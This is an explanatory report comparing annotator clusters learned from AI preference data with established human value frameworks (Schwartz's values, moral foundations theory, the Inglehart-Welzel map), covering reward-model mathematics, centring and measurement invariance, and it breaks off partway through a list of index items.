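# Do clusters learned from AI preference data recover established human value dimensions?

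## What is being compared

People who use AI chatbots disagree about what makes a good answer. The companies that build chatbots have a large record of this disagreement because they ask people to choose between responses and train on the choices. Psychologists and political scientists have worked for decades on a related problem, measuring what people consider important with questionnaires given in many countries. A value framework is a theory of what people consider important, together with the questionnaire that measures it. Well-known examples are Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values and the two cultural dimensions of Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel.

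Algorithms can sort raters of AI responses into groups or along scales using only the raters' choices. The question is whether these groups or scales resemble the ones that the questionnaires produce. If they do, raters' choices might serve as a rough measure of their values. Otherwise, a developer who labels a group of users "traditional" may be describing something else, such as a taste for long answers.

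### Preference data and reward models

Preference data record which response a person, called the annotator, chose or rated higher from a set of AI responses, called the candidate set. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common method in which the annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and rates them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often record only which response was preferred and discard how strongly. The preferred response isn't necessarily good, since both may be wrong and one just less so. AI models can now make these judgments too, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

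Two public datasets appear often in research on disagreement because both record which annotator made which choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, introduced PRISM, for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries completed a survey in late 2023. Of these, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, many of them about their values or a controversy, and rated up to four competing replies using a slider recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It includes 2,582 prompts judged by at least ten people each, and the researchers generated each set of candidate responses to express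 different values.

A reward model is trained on preference data to score how much people would like a response. Developers usually take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to score the responses annotators chose above the ones they rejected. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, which is why the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

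The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength p, and the probability that response A beats response B is A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, gives a second form:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that an annotator chooses the higher-scoring response depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. In training, the penalty for each recorded choice is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the response the annotator chose. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. Minimising the average penalty moves the scores towards the gaps that best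 reproduce how often people chose each response.

### What a single score hides

The formula has no term for the annotator, so each response gets one score for all annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model.

They also proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Borda count is a voting rule that reflects how many people prefer a response but not how much they care. They illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for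 low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but is a serious loss for the students who need the money.

Pooling can also make disagreement look like indifference. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one preferring option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, so the pooled probability is 0.5. In Bradley-Terry terms, the groups have score gaps of +1.39 and −1.39, but the pooled model has a gap of zero, as it would if every annotator had chosen at random. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the pooled probability.

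The losses add up across traits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a chatbot that is wrong for them on all three. If 60% of people were in the majority on each trait, and the traits were independent, only about 22% would be in the majority on all three.

### Clusters and latent dimensions

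One remedy is to group annotators by their behaviour. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a simple method, developed for labelling tasks such as spotting hate speech. It counts how often each pair of annotators gave the same label to the same text, then uses a clustering algorithm such as k-means on the table of agreements to group similar annotators. The researcher sets the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm is not given anyone's age, country or religion. However, the method requires annotators to have judged the same items. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two of its annotators rated the same item, and any grouping of them has to rely on a model of what the responses have in common.

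A cluster is a group of annotators whom an algorithm puts together because they make similar choices, which implies that they are a type of person. A latent dimension is a continuous scale, inferred from choices, on which annotators differ by degree. To infer one, researchers can estimate a few scoring rules that all annotators share and give each annotator a personal weight on every rule. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one person can penalise what another rewards.

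The difference is easy to miss because a clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not there are gaps between people. For example, k-means set to find three groups by height will return short, medium and tall people. Something similar seems to have happened in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), where k-means sorted 348 annotators of English texts into three clusters whose members labelled a text sexist 22%, 44% and 64% of the time on average. These look more like three sections of one scale, readiness to call something sexist, than three kinds of reader, though they could be either. For the Spanish annotators, the standard measure of fit favoured two clusters, but the researchers argued for three on other grounds.

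### Values and preferences

The word "value" has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning it is a numerical estimate of future reward, while in ordinary use it is a moral or ethical principle. Lambert complains that papers confuse the two. This report uses the ordinary sense. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, lists features that set values apart: they "transcend specific actions and situations", they serve as standards for judging actions and people, and each person ranks them by importance.

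A preference for one response is much narrower than a value, because it depends on the candidate set. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) likewise treats preferences as situational expressions over the available options, and values as higher-order goals that need interpreting in context. Two people who care equally about tradition may choose different replies, and two people may choose the same reply for unrelated reasons. On the second point, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says that preferences "bundle values with other signals indiscriminately".

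People can partly distinguish shallow preferences from deep values. In a check for the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), 28 participants rated pairs of statements on a scale from shallow preference to deep value. They placed the shallow ones clearly nearer the shallow end, but sorting the pairs by these ratings was correct only 70% of the time.

### Six annotators and four choices

In an invented example that combines these distinctions, six annotators each choose between two replies to each of four prompts. Two prompts are messages about a bereavement and a newborn child, and each has one reply with a religious tone and one with a secular tone. The other two are questions about boiling an egg and restarting a laptop, and the replies to each differ only in length.

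| Annotator | Bereavement | Newborn | Egg | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | religious | religious | long | long |
| Ben | religious | religious | long | long |
| Carla | religious | religious | short | short |
| Dan | secular | secular | long | long |
| Eva | secular | secular | long | long |
| Finn | secular | secular | short | short |

In the first two columns, Ana, Ben and Carla choose one way and Dan, Eva and Finn choose the other. In the last two, Carla and Finn choose one way and everyone else chooses the other. Neither split predicts the other, since two of the three people on each side of the religious split like long answers. Ana agrees with Carla on two of the four choices and with Dan on the other two.

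The six annotators split three to three on religion, so a pooled reward model would score the two replies equally and not capture the disagreement. They favor longer replies four to two, so the longer reply would score 0.69 higher. A chatbot trained on these scores would write longer replies and show no leaning on religion, even though each annotator was perfectly consistent about it.

An algorithm that looks for two clusters can return only one of the splits. If each choice counts as 0 or 1, k-means returns the religious split, because it leaves slightly less variation inside the groups (2.67 units, against 3.00 for the split by length). If the researcher adds a third prompt on which the replies differ in length, the clusters change even though the annotators' preferences do not. The religious split then leaves 4.00 units and the length split still leaves 3.00, so k-means separates the people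 who like long answers from the people who like short ones.

The split on religious tone is the obvious candidate for a value, since religion and tradition appear in the established frameworks and length does not. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) classes verbosity as style, along with reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, and keeps all four separate from its profiles of people's values. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep replies to about 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. But the table alone cannot show that Carla's choices reflect a religious value, because she may have no religious belief and simply find the religious replies warmer. Two choices about family events are also weak evidence of a priority that is supposed to hold across situations. To find out, we would need to see what she chooses in other settings or give her a questionnaire.

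General quality evidently drives many of the choices real annotators make, even in conversations about values, which gives some reason for caution here. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons PRISM participants gave in their written feedback on conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% of the feedback explicitly attributed the choice to agreement with the participant's values. The true share may well be higher, because people do not always write down why they liked a response.

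### Three meanings of "recover"

The claim that preference data recover a value framework can mean that the data produce the same groups of people, the same axes, or the same ordering of people along an axis as the framework. The data could do one of these without doing another.

Suppose the six annotators also fill in a questionnaire about religious belief, and score 90 (Ana), 80 (Ben), 70 (Carla), 60 (Dan), 20 (Eva) and 10 (Finn). Everyone who picked the religious replies scores higher than everyone who did not, so the order of the scores is consistent with their choices. But clustering the scores would produce different groups. The largest gap is between Dan and Eva, so Dan would be grouped with the believers, even though his choices put him in the secular group.

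Different axes can also describe the same differences between annotators. Tone and length are a natural pair in the example, but "tone plus length" and "tone minus length" would describe the same six people just as well. Eldagla and colleagues show that this holds generally for models like theirs, because one can transform the shared scoring rules and apply the reverse transformation to the personal weights without changing any predicted choice. The data determine the space in which annotators differ, but the analyst chooses the axes within it. An analyst who can rotate the axes until one resembles a known value dimension will find a resemblance more easily than one who must use the axes as given.

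Even if both methods find the same axes, they may not rank people in the same order along them. For example, both might find a religious dimension in the population, but four choices may be too few to place Carla on it confidently. Value questionnaires also mostly return scores on scales, so anyone who claims that the groups match must first decide where to divide those scales into groups.

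## Schwartz's values and the moral foundations

Some value frameworks compare countries, but annotators are individuals, so the obvious theories to compare with clusters of annotators are Schwartz's theory of basic values and moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a handful of kinds. Both describe differences between individuals. Psychologists have tested the questionnaires for both in dozens of countries, and some parts of each theory have held up much better than others. We shouldn't expect preference data to recover distinctions that often fail to appear in responses to a framework's own questionnaire.

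### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz's 1992 theory lists ten basic values and groups them into four higher-order values. The table follows their order around a circle, where the last row is next to the first.

| Higher-order value | Basic value | Goal | Parts in the later, refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, tolerance, nature |
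| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Undivided |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Rules, interpersonal |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Societal, personal |
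| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance, resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
| Between self-enhancement and openness | Hedonism | Pleasure | Undivided |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Undivided |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |

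Earlier psychologists had listed values, as Milton Rokeach did with his list of 36. Schwartz added a rule for how values relate to each other. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) compares values to the hues on a colour wheel, which blend into one another. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both, as a parachute jump can offer both stimulation and pleasure. Opposite values conflict, and the same jump is a poor way to pursue security. The theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them.

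The four higher-order values form two axes, openness to change against conservation and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Because the values lie on a circle, the axes could equally well run diagonally, and Schwartz later named the diagonals too. One sets a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) against a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement). The other sets growth (openness and self-transcendence) against self-protection (conservation and self-enhancement). Eldagla and colleagues found the same freedom to rotate the axes in models of preference data, and much of the evidence below favours the diagonals.

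The number of values is also partly a matter of choice. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz and colleagues divided six of the ten values, as the table shows, and added face (the wish to protect one's public image) and humility (the recognition of one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things), for a total of 19. Data from 6,059 people in ten countries supported the finer division. Since the theory describes a continuum, a researcher who looks for exactly ten clusters of annotators would be looking for divisions that Schwartz made for convenience.

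### From answers to a circle

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, asked people to rate 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). This worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes what matters to a person, for example someone who tries to follow the customs handed down by their religion or family. The word "values" never appears in the questionnaire. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and the score for a value is the average of its items. The scale has four degrees of similarity and two of dissimilarity because most people think well of most values, and finer steps are needed to distinguish their answers.

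The questionnaire has several versions. The European Social Survey, which has questioned national samples every two years since 2002, uses 21 items. The newest version has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values.

Researchers look for Schwartz's circle by starting with the correlations between items across respondents. People who see themselves in the portrait of an adventurer also tend to see themselves in the pleasure-seeker, and less often in the person who always follows rules. Multidimensional scaling turns these correlations into a map by moving points, one for each item, until pairs with high correlations lie close together and pairs with low correlations lie far apart. A number called stress measures how poorly the final distances match the correlations. On maps of value items, the items for one value tend to share a wedge, and the wedges tend to follow Schwartz's order.

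Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, point out that distances on the map show only which correlations are higher than others. If every correlation in the data is positive, items on opposite sides of the map are still positively correlated, but less strongly than neighbouring items. A circular map alone therefore doesn't show that people who embrace stimulation reject security.

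### Subtracting each person's mean

Some respondents rate nearly every portrait as similar to themselves, while others rate hardly any that way. Researchers usually correct for this difference in scale use by centring, which means subtracting each person's mean rating over all items from each of that person's scores. Schwartz also has a theoretical reason for centring, which is that values guide behaviour through trade-offs, so a value's importance relative to the person's other values should matter rather than its absolute importance.

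Suppose Carla, one of the six invented annotators, rates one portrait for each of the ten values. Her ratings add up to 43, so her mean rating is 4.3.

| Value | Rating | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5 | +0.7 |
| Benevolence | 6 | +1.7 |
| Tradition | 5 | +0.7 |
| Conformity | 4 | −0.3 |
| Security | 5 | +0.7 |
| Power | 2 | −2.3 |
| Achievement | 4 | −0.3 |
| Hedonism | 4 | −0.3 |
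| Stimulation | 3 | −1.3 |
| Self-direction | 5 | +0.7 |

Someone who rated every portrait one point lower than Carla did would get the same centred scores. A respondent who also gave tradition a 5, but whose mean rating was 5.5, would score −0.5 on it. Tradition is therefore a fairly high priority for Carla and a low one for this respondent, even though both gave it the same rating.

Centring can itself make values look opposed, because the centred scores always add up to zero. If Carla had given universalism a 6, her mean would have risen to 4.4 and each of her other nine scores would have dropped by 0.1, although her opinion of those values was the same. Over many respondents this pulls the correlations down. If k values all vary equally, the sum of their centred scores has a variance of zero, and writing r for the average correlation between them gives:

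k + k(k − 1)r = 0, so r = −1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation has to be −0.11 for ten values and −0.33 for the four higher-order values, whatever people believe.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centred ratings in six samples, the largest of which covered 54,673 people in 29 European countries. Between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive, depending on the sample. Centring also made the arrangement of the values more circular. When they fitted the largest sample to a perfect circle, the stress, a measure of misfit, was 0.101 for the raw ratings and 0.045 for the centred ones. But the circular arrangement appeared in both kinds of data, so centring exaggerates it without creating it. Rudnev and colleagues found much the same for the four higher-order values. Without centring,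 almost all the correlations were positive, even between opposites, but their rank order hardly changed. When Schwartz's theory calls two values opposed, this usually means that people who care more about one care relatively less about the other, though they may well consider both important.

A person's mean rating may reflect more than a habit of answering. Borg and Bardi found that people with higher means were more likely to say they had a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22), and they suggest that some people are simply more guided by values than others. Centring would remove that information. It can also change findings about a single value. For example, the correlation between tradition and self-rated health was −0.10 with raw scores and −0.22 with centred ones. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, used simulated data to test whether raw or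 centred scores came closer to the true scores. Centring did better when a common tendency affected all the ratings, except where the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev declined to give a general rule because researchers don't know which case applies to their real data. Anyone who compares clusters of annotators with value scores would be wise to try both raw and centred scores.

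### When scores are comparable between groups

A questionnaire can work well in two countries and still not allow a comparison between them. Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups, and it comes in levels. The levels are easiest to see in the usual model of how a person answers an item:

rating = intercept + loading × value + error

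Here "value" is the value's true importance to the person. The loading is how much the rating rises when that importance rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected rating for someone at zero on the importance scale.

- **Configural invariance** means that the same items belong to the same values in every group.
- **Metric invariance** means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare correlations between groups, for example whether tradition goes with religious attendance more strongly in Poland than in France.
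- **Scalar invariance** means that the intercepts are equal as well. Only then can they compare averages.

Suppose keeping religious and family customs is ordinary politeness in one country, so people there rate the portrait about those customs half a point higher than equally traditional people in another country. The loading could be the same in both countries, but the difference in intercepts would make the first country look more traditional than it is. Ranking individual PRISM participants from different countries on a single tradition scale would also assume scalar invariance.

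To test the levels, researchers fit the model to all groups at once, first letting loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then requiring equal loadings, then requiring equal intercepts too. If the fit barely worsens at a step, the groups pass that level. Researchers often measure fit with the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and 0.90 is acceptable. A drop of more than about 0.01 between steps counts as failure.

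### The test in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch ran these tests on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, who answered the 57-item questionnaire in 32 languages between 2017 and 2020. The comparative fit index was as follows.

| Higher-order value | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
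| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Requiring equal loadings across groups barely worsened model fit for the first three higher-order values, which passed the metric level. Self-enhancement failed even at the configural level on a second fit measure, and it came close to the metric threshold only after the researchers adjusted the model. None of the four came close to passing the scalar level, so the data can't be used to rank the 49 groups on any of these values. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this because scalar invariance is rare with so many groups, and they note that smaller sets of countries might pass.

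The results largely supported the circle itself. On a map of the pooled data, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. The researchers then rotated each group's map to match the pooled one as closely as possible and measured the similarity on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.85 is a clear mismatch. Similarity on the first dimension, roughly social against personal focus, exceeded 0.90 in all 49 groups. On the second, roughly growth against self-protection, it exceeded 0.90 in 40 groups and fell below 0.85 in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines. Similarity on the second dimension was higher in countries with a higher Human Development Index, the United Nations measure of income, health and education (a correlation of 0.48).

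Reliability, the share of variation in a score that is not measurement error, was higher for the broad values than for the narrow ones. The usual estimate, Cronbach's alpha, averaged 0.84 for the four higher-order values, 0.76 for the ten and 0.70 for the 19. Humility, one of the 19, averaged 0.47 and reached the modest threshold of 0.60 in only four groups. The shorter questionnaires are even less reliable. The 21-item version averages 0.57 for the ten basic values, which is low enough to hide much of any real agreement with clusters of annotators.

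These results come from the questionnaire's creator and a long-standing collaborator, and most of the samples were people who were easy to recruit, often students. But other teams have obtained similar results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the same questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it consistently measured all 19 values and the four higher-order ones.

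### From a circle to an ellipse

Earlier research had also found the weaker second dimension. Any sample of a few hundred people will deviate slightly from the circle by chance, so Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures*, tested whether chance could explain the deviations. They used a student sample and a teacher sample from each of 38 countries. Chance explained some of the deviations but not all. Students fitted the average structure better than teachers, and Western samples fitted it better than non-Western ones. The contrast between growth and protection was also sharper in more developed countries. The correlation between the two ranged from about −0.7 in some samples to −0.2 in others.

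Rudnev and colleagues pooled 376 samples from 104 countries, with about 466,000 respondents and three questionnaires. They centred all scores and calculated how the higher-order values correlate within countries.

| Pair of higher-order values | Position on the circle | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 |
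| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.41 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours | +0.09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | +0.08 |

These six correlations average −0.32, almost exactly the −0.33 that centring would produce if the four scores varied equally, so we can infer little from the minus signs alone. The differences between the pairs are more informative. If the values were evenly spaced around a circle, the four neighbouring pairs would have similar correlations, but two are slightly positive and two are clearly negative. The two positive pairs make up the social and personal sides. Within most countries, then, people differ mainly in whether they put others and the social order ahead of their own success and freedom, and less in whether they lean towards growth or self-protection.

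The second difference is larger in richer countries, where the correlations between neighbours were closer to zero, so people can more freely combine, say, openness with self-transcendence. The opposites had negative correlations in all 376 samples. Rudnev and colleagues, including Schwartz, conclude that the structure tends to have one dimension in less developed countries and two in more developed ones.

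Strack and Dobewall (2012) had already been blunter in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*. They thought earlier researchers had understated their own results by describing the fit in poorer countries as only "somewhat" poorer. To avoid the negative correlations that centring produces, they used raw ratings from 98 European Social Survey samples in 33 countries. Their model divides the variation in the 21 items among a general tendency to give high or low ratings, the social–personal axis and the growth–protection axis. The growth–protection share ranged from 22% in Austria in 2002 to 2% in Turkey in 2008, and it correlated at 0.76 with an index of development. In nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, it was below 5%, about as much as a single item contributes. The social–personal share ranged from 10% to 29% and had no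 such link with development. As the growth–protection axis shrinks, the circle of values flattens into an ellipse, and in those nine samples it was close to a line.

Answering habits could explain part of this. In the samples with a small growth–protection share, people had a much stronger tendency to rate everything similarly (the two shares correlated at −0.71), and such ratings reveal little about finer contrasts. However, centring removes most of that tendency, and Rudnev and colleagues still found the flattening in centred data from three questionnaires. A real difference between countries therefore seems likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

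The flattening also affects groups. Rudnev and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) that sorted Europeans into five classes by their value ratings. Four classes, with about 80% of the people, lay along the social–personal line. People in the fifth class rated both growth values highly, and some of the less developed countries had nobody in this class. The number of value groups an analyst finds may therefore depend on where the annotators live.

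A comparison with preference data is well supported if it uses the broad oppositions, especially openness against conservation and social against personal focus. The boundaries between neighbouring values are much less reliable. Achievement was clearly distinct from the two kinds of power in only 22 of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers using the 21-item questionnaire could separate only seven of the ten basic values and had to merge the rest with their neighbours. Those seven showed metric but not scalar invariance. A clustering algorithm that merged tradition and conformity would do no worse than a questionnaire that many studies rely on.

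### Five foundations or two

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed, covers narrower ground. It concerns what people judge to be right or wrong, whereas Schwartz's values include goals such as pleasure and success that need not be moral at all. In its best-known form it has five foundations:

- care, the concern to protect the vulnerable
- fairness, which sustains cooperation
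- loyalty to one's group
- authority, or respect for hierarchy
- purity, also called sanctity, which condemns what seems degrading

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ, has six items for each foundation. In the first half, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, and in the second half they rate how much they agree with moral statements. Two extra items check whether people are paying attention.

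The theory also has a coarser version with two categories. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations because they hold groups together. An analyst of preference data has to decide how many dimensions to look for, so it matters whether five scales provide more information than these two categories would.

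Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used answers from 1,282 members of a Norwegian web panel as a benchmark for language models. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups were only 0.08 to 0.37. Measurement error lowers correlations, and the scales had reliabilities of just 0.62 to 0.72. The standard correction for this error raises the correlation between care and fairness to about 0.97 and those among the binding foundations to between 0.90 and 0.96, while no correlation between the groups rises above 0.56. If these reliability estimates are about right, Norwegians who score high on care nearly always score high on fairness too, and two scales would capture most of what the five measure. However, the estimates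 may be somewhat low, which would make the corrected correlations too high.

### Tests of the first questionnaire

The early evidence for five moral foundations came from a narrow group of people. In the main validation study (Graham et al., 2011), 80% of participants were from the United States, 87% were White and 63% were male, as Iurino and Saucier (2018) note in *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries*. All spoke English, and most were highly educated. When Iurino and Saucier tried the five-factor model in 27 countries, using a shorter form with four items per foundation, they had trouble getting it to fit at all.

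Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reached a more favorable conclusion the following year in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable Across WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Cultures* (2019). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They also used a short form, with data from 30 societies, and found that five factors fitted well in both kinds of culture and better than two. The studies may disagree because this one compared two large blocs of societies, and a structure can hold on average in a bloc while failing in some of its countries. "Stable" is also a modest claim here. The loadings differed between the blocs, so the questionnaire passed the configural level but failed the metric one. By the standards above, this makes even correlations with a foundation hard to compare between Western and non-Western annotators.

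Invariance can also fail within a single country. Davis and colleagues (2016), in *The Moral Foundations Hypothesis Does Not Replicate Well in Black Samples*, found equal loadings for Black and White participants but unequal intercepts. A difference between the two groups' average scores on purity, for example, could therefore reflect how they read the items. This matters for any plan to measure American annotators with the MFQ.

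Other researchers have questioned the number of foundations. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, started from a version of the theory with a sixth foundation, liberty. In a large sample of British voters they found three factors, which they named traditionalism, compassion and liberty. The first two look much like the binding and individualizing groups. *Remapping the foundations of morality* found more factors. None of the existing models fitted its first sample of 2,271 people, and the model that did fit had seven domains, a general moral factor and a "tilt" factor that separates the political left from the right. That model also fitted four further samples, with 9,225 people from Western and Eastern countries. Adding factors nearly always improves the fit, so the model's fit in the new samples is better evidence for it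 than its fit in the first.

Part of the trouble comes from the questionnaire's two halves, one for relevance ratings and one for agreement ratings. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people and found that their model fit much better when it let each answer depend on the type of item as well as on the foundation. People who call one consideration relevant tend to call others relevant, whatever the moral content. Schwartz ratings have a similar problem, since some people give higher ratings overall than others do. But subtracting each person's mean rating would not solve it in the moral foundations questionnaire, because the same person can give high relevance ratings and low agreement ratings.

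### The revised questionnaire

The theory's founders responded with a new instrument, the MFQ-2, which Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) and developed with data from 25 populations. The largest change is that they split fairness into equality (people should be treated alike) and proportionality (people should get what they have earned). With care, loyalty, authority and purity, this makes six foundations.

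The split could matter for AI responses. Suppose a chatbot gives advice on dividing a bonus among colleagues, and one annotator wants equal shares while another wants shares that match each person's work. They might both score high on the old fairness scale but would choose different replies. A researcher with only the old questionnaire would conclude that their disagreement had nothing to do with fairness, even though it was almost entirely about fairness.

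Independent tests of the MFQ-2 are at an early stage. A recent reanalysis of answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana found first hints that the six scales measure what they should, including expected links with gender and religiosity. It found only weak support for sorting the scales into an individualizing and a binding group. A convenience sample from one university cannot settle the matter, but the result counts against assuming that the two groups are reliable where the finer foundations are in doubt. Schwartz's theory has a longer record. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of cross-cultural research, identified 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory and ten that used moral foundations.

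## The Inglehart-Welzel and Hofstede dimensions

The Inglehart-Welzel and Hofstede frameworks describe how countries differ, unlike Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. Inglehart and Welzel place countries on a map with two axes. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, scored countries on four dimensions and later added two more. Because these axes are few and easy to name, they are attractive labels for patterns an algorithm finds in preference data, and researchers have already written AI responses to express positions on the Inglehart-Welzel axes. But both frameworks rest on national averages, so the differences they describe between countries may not exist among people within a country.

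### Ten indicators and two axes

The map uses data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which have surveyed representative national samples since 1981. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), it mainly reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress participation, tolerance and quality of life. The classic version of the map uses ten indicators, five for each axis. The table lists the answers that count towards the traditional and survival ends.

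| Traditional | Survival |
|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Economic and physical security come before self-expression and quality of life |
| Children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination | I am not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| I am very proud of my nationality | I have not signed a petition and would not sign one |
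| More respect for authority would be a good thing | You have to be very careful about trusting people |

To build the map, analysts average each indicator within each country, which leaves a table with one row per country and ten columns. They then calculate how strongly the columns correlate. For example, countries where many people call God very important also tend to have many people who reject abortion. The analysts use factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce these correlations, and to estimate each indicator's loading on each factor. Finally, they rotate the factors so that each indicator loads strongly on one and weakly on the other.

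A country's position on an axis is a weighted sum of its averages, each expressed in standard deviations from the mean of all countries. Suppose a country lies 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations towards the traditional end on the five indicators in the left-hand column. With equal weights, its position would be 0.8 towards the traditional end, but the real weights depend on the loadings. The calculation uses only country averages, so the result would be the same whether or not the people who rejected abortion were also the ones who called God important.

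The two factors account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in the ten indicators. *Exploring the Unknown* reports that they appeared again when Inglehart and Welzel added 23 countries to the data.

The number of axes is less certain. In *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), the second of whom helped create the map, report that its 20 survey items yield two factors only if the analyst asks for two. Otherwise they yield one, mostly because the traditional and survival ends largely coincide. They also note that two of the axes underlying Schwartz's values match the map's axes after a 45-degree rotation. An analyst who reports that annotators differ in "self-expression" might therefore have reported a Schwartz value instead if they had rotated the axes differently.

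### Do the items belong together everywhere?

Country averages can form a neat pattern even if the survey items don't measure the same thing in each country. In 2016, the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods used World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014 to test whether the items behind both axes of the map, and behind the later indexes of secular and emancipative values, do measure the same thing. They concluded that most of these measures are comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls a similar attempt with Hermann Dülmer in which the countries differed so much that the models never converged on a solution.

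A more thorough test concerns emancipative values, which Welzel developed from self-expression values. They express a desire for freedom from domination, for oneself and for others. The index has 12 items in four groups of three:

- **Autonomy:** wanting children to learn independence and imagination, and not naming obedience as an important quality
- **Choice:** accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality
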